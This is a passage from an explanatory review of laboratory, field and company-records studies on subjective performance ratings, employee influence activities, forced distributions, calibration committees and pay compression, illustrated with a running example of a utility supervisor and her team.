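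The researchers compared nearly equal pay with a rule that left someone with nothing, so we can't easily tell how much of the harm came from ranking itself and how much from the size of the gaps between bonuses. Supervisors who could choose the bonuses paid workers almost equally. In the second experiment, 58 percent of their bonuses were exactly €15, a third of the €45 pool, and in the third, 70 percent were exactly €20 out of €60. Loberg and colleagues expect smaller gaps to reduce both the gain for people who work alone and the harm to teams.

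None of these experiments tests well whether forced distributions encourage lobbying. Loberg and colleagues did not let employees and supervisors talk to each other. In the main experiment by Berger and colleagues, the supervisor already knew each worker's output, so the workers could not exaggerate it. The theory predicts that employees near the border between two ratings will lobby harder, and an experimenter could check this by giving employees some way to change what the supervisor sees.

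### Sabotage and peer ratings

Berger and colleagues also found that the forced distribution lowered performance when workers had a simple way to sabotage each other, as Lazear's theory of pay equality predicts. Loberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2004), who found that larger gaps between prizes increased both productivity and sabotage.

Employees who rate their colleagues can sabotage them by giving unfairly low ratings. In an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), which Corgnet and colleagues summarize, people prepared letters and envelopes and competed for a prize. In one version, a supervisor judged their work. In another, their competitors' ratings also counted, and people underreported each other's performance to improve their own chances. Performance was lower with peer ratings.

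If Ruth asked Anders and Bea to rate each other under a forced distribution, they would have the same temptation. Carlos could tell her about the afternoons spent with him, but that would help a rival get a better rating. Peer ratings are probably safer where colleagues do not compete for the same bonuses.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how common open sabotage is at work. Participants usually have an easy way to do it and little reason to fear reprisals, whereas an employee who deletes a colleague's file may get caught. Loberg and colleagues saw no open sabotage in the card tasks, where employees sat face to face while the supervisor watched. But refusing to help is much safer than sabotage, and the prediction task suggests it can do considerable harm. Loberg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ferrin and Dirks (2003), in which people worked in pairs. Partners trusted each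 other less and shared less information when pay depended on outperforming the partner. They shared more when pay depended on the pair's joint performance.

### Ratings prepared for a committee

The theory predicts that supervisors who expect a check will move their ratings toward the middle. Patterson (2023), in *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, tested how supervisors rate subordinates when they expect a calibration committee of their peers. In the 2×2 online experiment, supervisors either did or did not expect a committee, and either did or did not receive guidance on how many people should get each rating. Such guidance is milder than a forced distribution. Kampkötter and Sliwka explain that a recommended distribution is not binding, so managers can still give more high ratings than it suggests.

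Supervisors who expected a calibration committee to review their ratings rated more leniently, especially when the subordinate had performed poorly. Guidance reduced leniency toward both low and high performers. It also weakened the committee's effect on ratings of low performers, so firms that use committees may benefit from providing guidance too.

The extra leniency toward low performers fits part of Prendergast and Topel's prediction, but they also predict that supervisors mark down their best people, which is not among Patterson's main findings. Supervisors may instead have wanted to look good to their peers, or they may have inflated their ratings because they expected the committee to cut them. Inflating ratings for that second reason would be an attempt to influence the committee, but the ratings alone cannot show whether supervisors did this.

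Supervisors prepare these ratings before a committee meets, and the committee can still undo the leniency. At the multinational company studied in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, committees lowered ratings more often than they raised them. Patterson suggests that if some lenient ratings remain, better performers may find them unfair and lose motivation.

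### Equal pay when employees can inflate their output

Corgnet and colleagues gave employees a direct way to influence their managers and tested whether equal pay made employees use it less. They divided 248 students at an American university into 62 organizations, each with one manager and three employees. The work was to add up tables of 36 numbers between 0 and 3, without pen or calculator, in five ten-minute periods. Each correct answer added 60 cents to the organization's production, and each wrong answer subtracted 30 cents. Participants could stop at any time and browse the internet in private. Managers could also work on tables and check how much each employee had produced, but they could not see what the employee was doing.

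The manager always received 40 percent of production. Under equal pay, each employee received 20 percent. Under discretionary pay, the manager divided the employees' 60 percent among them at the end of each period.

In about half of the organizations, employees also had a "boost" button. An employee could enter any amount, and the manager's screen then showed that much extra production under the employee's name, although true production did not change. Using the button froze the employee's screen for 30 seconds, about half the time it takes to complete a table. At the end of each period, the manager learned the organization's true total and so could tell that someone had exaggerated, but usually not who.

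Crossing the two pay schemes with the presence or absence of the button gave four groups of 15 or 16 organizations, with the following average production per period:

| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary pay | $18.62 | $16.25 |
| Equal pay | $16.34 | $17.64 |

Discretionary pay did better than equal pay by $2.28 when employees could not exaggerate, but equal pay did better by $1.39 when they could. Two sentences in the working paper reverse this comparison, but the paper's averages and regressions match the table.

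The 13 percent fall in production under discretionary pay, from $18.62 to $16.25, is unlikely to be due to chance, as is the change in the gap between the two pay schemes (p = 0.032). But the $1.39 advantage of equal pay could easily be due to chance (p = 0.194). The difference is small partly because managers with discretion could choose equal pay themselves, and did so in 22.5 percent of cases. Leaving those cases out lowers the p-value only to 0.11.

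Part of the change in the gap is also hard to explain. Production under equal pay was $1.30 higher with the button than without it, although the button could not add to true production. Adjusting for arithmetic skill shrinks the difference to about 65 cents, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that influence activity hurts production under discretionary pay than that equal pay is the best response to it.

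#### How employees used the button

Under discretionary pay, 79.2 percent of employees used the button at least once, and 55.0 percent used it in any given period. Those who used it exaggerated by $1.48 on average, but 68.2 percent of them added only the equivalent of two tables or less.

An employee who overstated their output by up to two tables received a share of the employees' pay that was 3.9 percentage points larger than that of someone with the same true output. Larger exaggerations brought no such gain, perhaps because managers did not believe them. When production was worth $16.25, the employees together received $9.75, so a small exaggeration raised the employee's pay by about 38 cents, which came out of the other two employees' pay. A single 30-second freeze reduced the whole organization's production by about half a table, or 30 cents, and the employee bore only part of that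 loss.

Employees with the button spent 79.0 percent of their time on the task, compared with 85.4 percent for those without it. Working time was therefore about 7.5 percent lower, while production was nearly 13 percent lower, so lost time probably explains only part of the fall in production. Corgnet and colleagues attribute the fall to weaker incentives. Among managers who checked output, an extra percentage point of true contribution raised an employee's share of the pay by 0.56 points without the button and by about 0.33 points with it. This link weakened partly because the managers' screens showed false figures and partly because the managers gave less weight to the figures they saw. An extra percentage point of displayed contribution raised an employee's share by 0.57 points without the button and by about 0.25 points with it.

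This agrees with the theory that pay should depend less on a measure when employees can manipulate it. If the analysis includes managers who never looked at an employee's production, the link between true contribution and pay still weakens, but the change could be due to chance (p = 0.253). The button also seems to have made pay less informative about ability. Without it, employees who had scored better on an earlier arithmetic test received more of the pay than others who contributed equally, but this advantage disappeared when the button was present.

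#### Why some employees exaggerated for nothing

Corgnet and colleagues expected nobody to use the button under equal pay, because impressing the manager could not earn an employee anything. Yet 35.8 percent of employees used it in a given period. Equal pay reduced influence activity by about a third.

Curiosity about the button may explain some of this, but employees kept using it over the five periods, when its use might have died out if they were only trying it out. Employees under equal pay also preferred the same small, believable exaggerations as employees under discretionary pay. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that people care about their standing in the manager's eyes, and cite an experiment in which Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) found that people on a flat wage would still pay to improve their relative position.

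An experiment by Sebald and Walzl, which Kampkötter and Sliwka describe, had a similar result. Employees could give up some of their own money to reduce their supervisor's earnings, and they did so when the supervisor rated them lower than they had rated themselves. This happened even when the ratings had no effect on pay. If the utility paid everyone the same but Ruth kept rating them, Carlos might still flatter her and be angry about a poor rating.

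The results do not match the simple model in which flatter pay reduces work and influence activity in the same proportion. When employees had the button, those under equal pay spent 82.8 percent of their time working, slightly more than the 79.0 percent under discretionary pay. One likely reason is that employees under equal pay still had an incentive to work, since each received 20 percent of the organization's production, or 12 cents for every table that anyone completed correctly. A firm that pays equal salaries regardless of output removes this incentive and should not expect the same result.

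The button also represents only wasteful influence activity, because it could mislead the manager but never give her useful information. The experiment may therefore make equal pay look better than it would be in a firm where managers get much of their information from the people they evaluate.

### Careers, recruitment and long relationships

Participants earned about $25 for an hour and a half in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, and employees earned €26 to €35 for two hours or more in those by Loberg and colleagues. Nobody could be promoted or dismissed. In firms, people who repeatedly come last in a forced distribution may lose their jobs, and employees often work for months between ratings. Loberg and colleagues think that higher stakes and longer periods might strengthen both the good and the bad effects they found. They also defend using students, arguing that the tasks required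 no professional knowledge and that most students have had some kind of job.

A forced distribution is unusually crude in groups of three. Suppose a firm divides its workforce into equal thirds by performance. Three employees picked at random will include one person from each third only 22 percent of the time. The rest of the time, a supervisor who must name a top, a middle and a bottom performer will put someone in the wrong third. Kampkötter and Sliwka make the same point about small teams in firms, and note that unjustified ratings are less likely in larger groups. But Loberg and colleagues point out that larger groups leave room for alliances, in which two employees help each other get ahead of the rest.

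The experimenters also decided who worked under which rule, and participants could not move to another employer. In a firm, the pay scheme affects who applies and who stays. Equal pay could raise the output of a fixed group of employees and still harm the firm if the best of them left, as many of Houston Oil and Minerals' managers and explorationists did when Tenneco bought the company. A forced distribution might attract competitive people and put off those who like to help. *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) tests whether the risk of sabotage affects which pay scheme Indian vegetable packers prefer.

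Long relationships could make influence activity more or less of a problem than it is in a laboratory. In the model that Corgnet and colleagues use, the manager can't credibly threaten to punish exaggeration in the last period, when nothing is left to protect, and she must pay the employees their full share whatever they have done. If Ruth catches Carlos exaggerating this year, she can refuse to believe him next year. His colleagues may also notice and make him stop, a possibility Corgnet and colleagues suggest for further research. But a long relationship also gives him time to become her friend, which anonymous participants at computer terminals can't do. Kampkötter and Sliwka cite call center records in which employees with the same measured performance received better ratings if they had worked longer under the same supervisor.

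## Field experiments on evaluators, promotions and pay gaps

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, but Carlos has all year to win Ruth over, and a promotion could affect the rest of his career. Field experiments come closer to his situation. Researchers randomly assign real employees to different rating, promotion or pay rules, then follow them at work for weeks or months. Economists have done this with civil servants in China, teachers in Pakistan, health workers in Sierra Leone and factory workers in India. Most of these employers are public bodies or schools. Public employers often have narrow pay scales and few large bonuses, so their employees may care more about a promotion or a permanent contract, and lobby harder for it, than employees of private firms would.

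### Hiding which supervisor will decide

China's "3+1 Supports" program hires college graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most of them want a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 percent get one. Each employee has two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and both assign tasks. Normally only one of them evaluates the employee, who knows from the start which one. De Janvry and colleagues report that employees try to please that supervisor by, for example, making tea, doing personal chores and picking up the supervisor's children from school.

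In 2017 the researchers ran an experiment with all 3,785 of the program's employees in two provinces. They told a random two-thirds of the employees which of their two supervisors, chosen by lot, would be the evaluator. They told the remaining third that the evaluator would be drawn at the end of the evaluation period. They did not tell the supervisors or the employees' colleagues who the evaluator was. About nine months later both supervisors rated each employee from 1 to 7, but only the evaluator's rating counted. Up to five colleagues also rated each employee anonymously.

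The evaluator's opinion affected careers. People the evaluator rated one point higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to get a permanent post, while the other supervisor's rating made no clear difference.

Because the researchers chose the evaluator at random, the two supervisors should have given similar ratings on average unless employees treated them differently. De Janvry and colleagues randomly numbered each employee's supervisors 1 and 2 and subtracted Supervisor 2's rating from Supervisor 1's. Among employees who knew their evaluator, this difference was 0.311 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher when Supervisor 1 was the evaluator than when Supervisor 2 was. That figure includes the evaluator's advantage twice, once for each supervisor, so known evaluators gave ratings about 0.16 points higher on average than the other supervisors did. Among employees who did not know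 their evaluator, there was no clear gap.

Colleagues noticed a little of this influence activity. When asked which supervisor would rate the employee higher, they were 5.8 percentage points more likely to name Supervisor 1 if the employee knew that Supervisor 1 was the evaluator, according to *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (De Janvry, He et al., 2020), an earlier working paper on the experiment. When the employee did not know, the difference was less than one point. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (VoxDev, 2022), a summary by the researchers, reports that 57 percent of colleagues correctly picked the evaluator when the employee knew who it was. Random guessing would get 50 percent, so colleagues must have missed most of the influence activity or taken it for ordinary work.

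Much of it was probably ordinary work. Employees who knew their evaluator were 7.2 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from that supervisor. They also improved more in the areas the evaluator considered important. Evaluators did not report assigning more tasks, so the employees had probably changed their own priorities. This is the productive kind of influence activity, like Carlos looking after the customers Ruth asks about.

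The evidence of flattery and favors is less direct. About 15 percent of employees named their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. Hiding the evaluator lowered this share by 3 percentage points but did not change the share who named their relationship with colleagues, whom they had no reason to influence.

The experiment also helps separate influence from favoritism, which Prendergast and Topel's theory attributes to the supervisor's own likes and dislikes. When employees knew who would evaluate them, evaluators rated those from their own home county 0.189 points higher than others. This advantage disappeared when the evaluator's identity was hidden, even though supervisors still knew where each employee came from. If supervisors had just preferred people from home, the advantage should have remained. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that employees found it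 easier to influence a supervisor from the same county, and that the shared origin did little by itself.

### How much performance improved

Hiding the evaluator improved most of the measures of performance that the researchers collected:

| Measure | Average | Change when employees did not know the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | 5.23 | +0.217 |
| Evaluator's rating (1–7) | 5.19 | +0.049 (could easily be due to chance) |
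| Other supervisor's rating (1–7) | 5.11 | +0.215 |
| Colleagues who called the employee hardworking | 43% | +2.8 points |
| Colleagues who thought the employee deserved a permanent post | 87% | +3.5 points |
| Monthly pay | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan (2.3%) |

The rise in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues were very generous, and on average 71 percent of them placed the employee in the top 10 percent of the organization. But this leniency does not explain the rise, because colleagues had no reason to be more lenient when the employee did not know the evaluator.

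The change in pay is useful because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the employee. Basic salaries were fixed, so the extra money came from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. Nurses gained about 116 yuan a month, equal to the pay for nearly six extra night shifts, but this estimate comes from only 193 nurses and is imprecise.

By the final survey, 929 employees, or 24.5 percent, had dropped out of the study (918, or 24.3 percent, in the working paper). In most cases the employee or a supervisor had moved to another post, which ended the relationship under study. Others had left for graduate school or a regular civil service job. Employees dropped out at similar rates whether or not they knew the evaluator. Most results held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that different kinds of people had left each group, but the estimates for pay became less certain.

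#### Other explanations

The gap in ratings does not seem to come from supervisors finding out that they were the evaluator and becoming more attentive or more generous. About 65 percent of the supervisors in the known-evaluator group learned of their role only after giving their ratings, and the gap was almost the same whether or not they had known. Evaluators were also no more familiar with the employee's work than the other supervisor was, and no more likely to have discussed it with the employee.

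Employees who did not know which supervisor would evaluate them received higher ratings from colleagues and higher bonuses. Neither depended on the supervisors' ratings, so employees could not have raised them by flattering both supervisors instead of working harder. Colleagues also reported no extra contact with these employees, which suggests that the employees had not started flattering them.

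The gain from hiding the evaluator does not seem to have arisen because some employees who knew their evaluator considered that supervisor hostile and gave up. Before the draw, the researchers had asked all employees which supervisor they would prefer. The gain was about the same when they compared the hidden-evaluator group only with employees who got the supervisor they wanted.

Employees who did not know which supervisor would evaluate them may have done a wider range of tasks because either one's opinion might count, and this explanation is harder to rule out. De Janvry and colleagues reply in the working paper that hiding the evaluator should then have helped most where the two supervisors had different priorities. In the data it helped less there, but the difference could be due to chance. In any case, this explanation partly overlaps with the researchers' own, because employees who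 do only the evaluator's tasks are already engaging in influence activity.

### Why employees spend their time differently

The working paper has a simple model of the choice employees face. Suppose an employee has 20 hours a week to divide between work, which both supervisors value, and influence activity, which pleases only the supervisor it is aimed at. An hour of either is equally tiring. If x is the hours of work and u is the hours spent on influencing a particular supervisor, let that supervisor's rating be

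rating = 4√x + u

The square root means each extra hour of work adds less than the one before. After x hours, another hour adds about 2/√x points.

If the employee knows which supervisor will do the evaluation, an hour spent influencing that supervisor adds one point to the rating that counts. The employee works until another hour of work would also add just one point, which happens at x = 4 hours, and spends the other 16 hours on influence. If the employee does not know which supervisor it will be, an hour of influence has a 50 percent chance of reaching the right one and adds half a point on average. Another hour of work adds more than that until x = 16, which leaves four hours for influence, or two for each supervisor.

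| | Work (hours) | Influence (hours) | Evaluator's rating | Other supervisor's rating | Rating from work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee knows the evaluator | 4 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Employee does not know | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

In this example, the evaluator's rating falls from 24 to 18 while the employee works four times as long. An organization that looked only at evaluators' ratings would wrongly conclude that performance had worsened. In the Chinese experiment, the evaluator's rating hardly changed. The published paper uses a more general model, in which that rating can rise or fall depending on how much supervisors value the work that benefits both of them.

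#### When supervisors want different things

Suppose one supervisor cares only about visits to villages and the other only about paperwork. If the employee knows that the first will be the evaluator, the best choice is still to spend four hours on visits and 16 on influence. If the employee does not know who the evaluator will be, an hour of either task counts only half the time, so work is as risky as influence. The employee then spends four hours on visits, four on paperwork and 12 on influence. Hiding the evaluator's identity therefore raises work from four hours to eight, whereas it raises work to 16 hours when both supervisors value the same work.

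The working paper also finds that hiding the evaluator helped less when one supervisor knew the employee's work much better than the other did. It helped more for cautious employees, perhaps because they did not want to spend effort on a supervisor whose opinion might not count. The evidence for both patterns is fairly weak.

#### A remedy that keeps the evaluator's judgment

Hiding the evaluator does not restrict what the evaluator can take into account. Suppose Ruth shared the supervision of her team with Omar, and the utility picked one of them at random in December to set the bonuses. If it picked Ruth, she could still give Bea credit for restoring the hospital's gas supply. But Carlos would have less reason to flatter Ruth all year, since Omar might decide instead. In the earlier illustration of pay and influence, this is similar to lowering k, the ease of influence, without lowering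 b, the pay for each unit of performance.

Hiding the evaluator requires two supervisors who can both see the work. If Omar worked in another building, Carlos might concentrate on whatever Omar could see, such as the number of complaints closed. De Janvry and colleagues note that hiding the evaluator may not improve performance if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organization can identify that supervisor and commit to using him. They did not test a seniority rule or a formula, so the experiment does not directly compare hiding the evaluator with limiting the evaluator's discretion.

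### Ratings, test scores and equal raises in Pakistani schools

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, report a randomized trial with teachers in 230 Pakistani schools that directly compared a supervisor's judgment with a formula. Some teachers received raises based on a manager's evaluation, others received raises based on students' test scores, and a third group had no performance incentive. The trial's registration, *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (Andrabi and Brown, 2019), gives more detail. Teachers without an incentive all got the same raise of about 7 percent, roughly twice the rise in the cost of living. Under the subjective scheme, a supervisor, usually the principal or vice principal, rated each teacher's effort to improve students' academic performance from 0 to 100 and wrote a short justification.

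Both schemes raised test scores by similar amounts compared with the equal raise, so the supervisors' judgment did as well as the formula even on the results that the formula rewarded. The formula did worse than judgment on other student outcomes. Teachers' attendance rose when supervisors set the raises, and teaching quality fell when the raises depended on test scores.

Andrabi and Brown attribute most of these effects to noise and distortion. A measure is noisy if luck has a large effect on it, and distorted if it rewards some parts of the job and leaves out others. A test score can be both, since a teacher may get a weak class one year, and tests miss much of what children learn at school. Sears's pay plan for its mechanics was distorted in the same way.

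When raises are equal, teachers gain nothing by lobbying for a larger one, but they also have less reason to improve test scores. Unlike the employees on equal pay in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, these teachers did not earn a share of their group's output.

J-PAL's *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan* raises the concern that favoritism could limit the effectiveness of subjective pay. Average test scores rose in these schools, so any favoritism was not severe enough to prevent that. Principals could still have given some teachers undeserved raises, since the average does not show whether the right people got the money. The principals also had to rate a specific kind of effort and justify each rating, so the result applies better to guided judgment than to unrestricted discretion.

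### Promoting health workers by performance

A rule can also be based on performance in more than one part of the job. Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta tested such a rule for promotions with Sierra Leone's health ministry. Community health workers visit households to give basic care and advice, especially to pregnant women and young children. They work in groups of about eight. Each group is attached to a local health post and advised by a supervisor, usually a former health worker. When a supervisor leaves, one of the group gets the job.

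Under the old system, the head of the health post usually decided whom to promote. Only 41 percent of health workers thought their supervisor had been the best performer when promoted (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta 2025, *Promotions and Productivity*). Connections may explain this. At the time of promotion, 70 percent of supervisors had more connections to the head of the health post than the other candidates did, but only 20 percent had the best performance (slides on the same experiment, Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta 2024, *Promotions and Productivity*).

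The experiment covered 372 health posts and 2,009 health workers. In a random half of the posts, district health officials committed to promoting workers based on the number and length of their visits. The researchers measured both by surveying households and making unannounced checks. The other posts kept the old system. The share of workers who thought the best performer would always beat a well-connected rival rose from 51.5 to 79.9 percent under the new system and stayed near half under the old one.

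Ten months later, households under the new system reported 8.2 visits over six months compared with 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. The average visit was also 15 percent longer, so workers had not made more visits by shortening them. Only nine supervisor posts had become vacant, so nearly all of the gain came from workers who hoped for a future promotion.

The gain was largest among workers with a good chance of promotion:

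- Workers whose supervisor had ranked them in the top three of their group made 38 percent more visits. Lower-ranked workers showed a smaller rise, which could be due to chance.
- Workers whose supervisor was within five years of retirement age made 45 percent more visits. The gain was about a third as large, in visits, for those whose supervisor was younger.

This is similar to the prediction for forced distributions that a prize mainly motivates people who are close to winning it. But the lower-ranked workers did not slack off, as they might have if the new system had convinced them they had no chance.

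The merit system is itself a fairly rigid rule, since it replaced the health post head's discretion with a measure of performance. The 22 percent gain is therefore evidence that limiting discretion can help, at least when the rule rewards good work. It is not evidence for promotion by seniority, because the old system was discretionary and no health post in the experiment promoted people purely by length of service.

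The new system also depended on good measurement. Deserranno and colleagues point out that household surveys cost more than government records, but that the records often rely on workers' own inflated reports. If promotions had depended on those reports, health workers could have inflated their performance, as Corgnet and colleagues' participants could inflate their output by pressing a button.

### When a larger pay step helps or hurts

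The same experiment tested how the supervisor's pay affects the health workers below. Health workers earned 150,000 leones a month, about $17.50, and supervisors earned 250,000, about $29. About two-thirds of the workers did not know the supervisor's pay. The researchers told workers at a random half of the posts the true figure, which made the reward for promotion seem larger to those who had guessed too low and smaller to those who had guessed too high. Nobody's actual pay changed. They did this under both promotion systems:

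| Effect on visits of learning the supervisor's pay | New system, based on performance | Old system, based on discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Worker had guessed too low, so the pay step seemed larger | +23% | −27% |
| Worker had guessed too high, so the pay step seemed smaller | −21% | No clear effect |

Workers who had guessed correctly showed no clear change under either system, so the phone call with this information probably affected effort only by correcting wrong guesses.

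The difference between +23 and −27 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), although the 23 percent gain is less certain. The researchers planned in advance to compare the two promotion systems, but they decided to separate workers by their guesses only after learning that many had guessed too high. These results are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the 22 percent gain from the merit system.

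Deserranno and colleagues consider two explanations for why a larger reward would make people work less. Workers may lose motivation because they find a large pay gap unfair when promotions do not go to the best performers. Or they may want the promotion more and spend their time lobbying for it. The researchers favor the first explanation, because workers who learned of a larger gap were no more likely to have talked with the head of the health post and spent no more time on tasks unrelated to patients.

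But lobbying was unusually hard for these workers. They typically lived far from the health post, and half of them had never spoken to its head. Carlos sees Ruth every day. If the utility made the next promotion more valuable and left the choice to her, he might well lobby her more and also resent the system.

Under the old system, where managers promoted at their own discretion, a larger perceived pay gap did harm, but workers who learned that the supervisor earned less than they had thought did not make measurably more visits, so the results don't show that compressing pay helps in such firms. Under the merit system, a smaller perceived gap reduced visits by 21 percent. A firm choosing between narrowing the gap and promoting on performance should therefore probably change its promotion system first. This is an inference from workers' beliefs about the gap between two ranks, and pay gaps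 between people doing the same job may work differently.

### Unequal pay among coworkers

Breza and colleagues studied pay gaps among Indian manufacturing workers in an experiment described in Innovation Growth Lab's *Relative Pay Comparisons in the Workplace*. In some teams, all workers earned the same daily wage. In others, each worker's wage depended on their productivity before the experiment. The researchers could therefore compare people who earned the same amount but whose coworkers earned different amounts.

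In the 2016 working paper, Breza and colleagues found that unequal pay reduced output by 0.24 standard deviations and attendance by 12 percent. The effects grew stronger in later weeks. Coworkers on unequal pay were also worse at cooperating when cooperation would have benefited them. But when workers could clearly see who was more productive, unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cooperation.

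Lobbying is unlikely to explain the result, because wages depended on past output, which workers could not change by flattering a manager. Firms therefore have a reason to compress pay even if workers cannot influence their managers. Breza and colleagues suggest that the result helps explain when pay compression is likely to arise. The pay gaps reflected real differences in productivity, so paying better workers more can hurt morale even when they deserve it.

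This is a problem for discretionary pay, since one reason to rely on a manager's judgment is to reward work that no formula counts. Suppose Ruth learns that Anders spends afternoons teaching Carlos and gives Anders a larger bonus for it. Bea knows only that she and Anders closed about the same number of complaints, so she may think Ruth is playing favorites and stop making an effort. Ruth could avoid this by paying them the same, but she could also tell Bea what Anders did.

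## Company records on forced rankings, rating committees and overrides

Companies keep records of ratings, bonuses, promotions and departures, often for hundreds or thousands of employees over several years. Researchers who obtain these records can study ordinary managers whose decisions affect real careers. But these studies lack random assignment, and the records rarely include an independent measure of how well employees performed or how much they lobbied.

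### How committees change supervisors' ratings

*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, by Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, uses three years of ratings from the internal audit department of a large multinational. According to an Emory Business article on the study, 110 supervisors gave more than 1,300 ratings to over 680 employees, and 12 committees then reviewed the ratings.

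The committees changed about a quarter of the ratings. Strategic Finance reports that about 80 percent of the changes were downward. The cuts were also larger than the increases. Committees tended to lower ratings given by generous supervisors and raise those given by strict ones, which made ratings from different supervisors easier to compare.

This reduced leniency bias but made centrality bias worse. Suppose Ruth proposes a 5 for Anders, a 4 for Bea and a 3 for Carlos. If the committee cuts Anders to a 4, the team's average falls from 4 to 3.67, but he and Bea now have the same rating. Cutting Carlos to a 2 would lower the average by the same amount and widen the differences. The committees in the study concentrated on ratings that looked too high, which left employees' ratings closer together. Sedatole warns in Emory Business that firms may lose their best performers by giving them the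 same ratings as everyone else.

Some of this narrowing may be harmless. If Ruth and Omar manage equally good teams but her ratings average 4 and his average 3, moving both averages to 3.5 narrows the spread across the department without hiding any real difference between employees. The narrowing does harm when ratings within a team also move closer together.

Committees were less likely to change the ratings of employees further below them in the hierarchy. Demeré and colleagues interpret this as deference to supervisors who know much more than the committee does. Such deference makes sense if the supervisor is honest, but it also means that flattering the supervisor should work best where the committee knows least, because the committee will probably let a rating based on flattery stand.

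Supervisors also seem to have learned from the corrections. After a committee lowered an employee's rating, the supervisor tended to rate that employee lower the next time, and after an increase the supervisor tended to rate them higher. Supervisors would have learned the committee's standard, which may or may not have been more accurate than their own. Part of the pattern could arise without learning. If Anders has a lucky year, Ruth may give him a 5 that the committee cuts to a 4. The next year his luck is ordinary, and Ruth gives him a 4 without thinking about the committee.

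In a survey of the company's employees, better performers generally considered the appraisal system fair, while weaker performers considered it unfair and saw favoritism. The company took this as evidence that the system was working, since it wanted above all to keep its best people. But people tend to like a system that rates them well, so the survey is weak evidence that the ratings were right.

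### Why bunched ratings may be honest

If we don't know how people actually performed, it is hard to tell whether a committee makes ratings more accurate. Bunched ratings do not prove that a supervisor is hiding something. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, show that a manager who wants to be accurate will also bunch ratings if luck affects what she sees.

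In their example, employees' true competence averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8, so about two-thirds of them fall between 42 and 58. Their manager, Alice, sees only their performance, to which luck adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of 6. Her best estimate of an employee's competence is

estimate = average + (observed performance − average) × θ² ÷ (θ² + σ²)

where θ is the standard deviation of competence and σ that of luck. The fraction here is 64 ÷ 100, or 0.64. Alice therefore estimates that an employee who performs at 60 has a competence of 56.4, and one who performs at 40 has a competence of 43.6. Across all employees her estimates have a standard deviation of only 6.4, a fifth less than true competence has.

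Alice also becomes lenient if she feels worse about rating people too low than too high. In the example, she considers it six times as bad, so she adds 5.1 points to every estimate and gives these two employees 61.5 and 48.7. Both the bunching and the inflation would disappear if she could observe competence perfectly. If the firm instead ordered her to spread her ratings out, she would have to exaggerate differences that may be due to luck.

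In the 1980s, the drug company Merck rated employees on a scale of thirteen categories. Golman and Bhatia report that the vast majority received one of the top five ratings, and that over 70 percent of these employees were in three categories. Leniency very likely contributed, but caution or careful hiring may have too, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

In the model, managers who pool independent observations of an employee should worry less about luck and be more willing to give ratings far from the average. The multinational's committees instead brought ratings closer together, which suggests that they were mainly correcting generosity rather than adding new information about individuals. However, supervisors' original ratings may not have been best estimates.

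### When the committee also judges the supervisor

A committee that sees the ratings a supervisor gives can also use them to judge the supervisor. Grabner and colleagues studied this at one of the largest member firms of an international network that provides auditing, tax and consulting services. Their records cover 952 supervisors from 2010 to 2012, for a total of 1,796 supervisor-years.

At the firm, the leader of each project rates the employees who work on it. At the end of the year, each employee's supervisor combines these ratings with other information and a personal impression, and usually proposes an overall rating from 1 to 5. The supervisors then meet with the partners. They present their subordinates one by one, other members add what they know from working with each person, and the committee decides the final ratings. After the committee has rated the non-managers, the supervisors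 leave the room and the remaining members, who have just heard how each supervisor argued, evaluate the supervisors.

Several kinds of rating behavior went together with the supervisor's own results:

| Supervisor's behavior | Supervisor's own rating (1–5) | Supervisor's chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed ratings that the committee cut by more than usual | 0.08 points lower | No clear direct difference |
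| Submitted initial ratings only for top performers | 0.23 points lower | No clear direct difference |
| Differentiated more between subordinates | No clear difference | About 28 percent higher |

The last row compares a supervisor at the 25th percentile of differentiation, who gave all subordinates the same rating, with one at the 75th percentile, who differentiated about as much as someone who rates two subordinates one point apart. The link between differentiation and promotion was stronger for supervisors with more subordinates, probably because the members of a large team are less likely to all perform equally well. One partner told the researchers that "it is striking when a supervisor only has good subordinates".

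Grabner and colleagues argue that the firm treats selfishness and lack of skill differently. Inflating ratings makes a supervisor look good this year, so the committee lowers the supervisor's own rating for the same year, which reduces their pay and indirectly harms their chance of promotion. Giving honest criticism is a skill that matters even more in senior jobs, so the firm rewards it with promotion. Supervisors suffered no penalty when the committee raised the ratings they had given, which fits this account because supervisors don't benefit from making their own team look bad.

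The results also allow a rough estimate of whether supervisors benefit from inflating ratings. Supervisors' own ratings were about 0.08 points higher when their subordinates' final ratings averaged one point higher. A supervisor who inflated the team's ratings by half a point would therefore gain about 0.04 points if the committee left them unchanged, while one whose ratings the committee visibly cut would lose about 0.08. If these relationships are causal, supervisors would benefit on average only when the committee caught the inflation less than about a third of the time.

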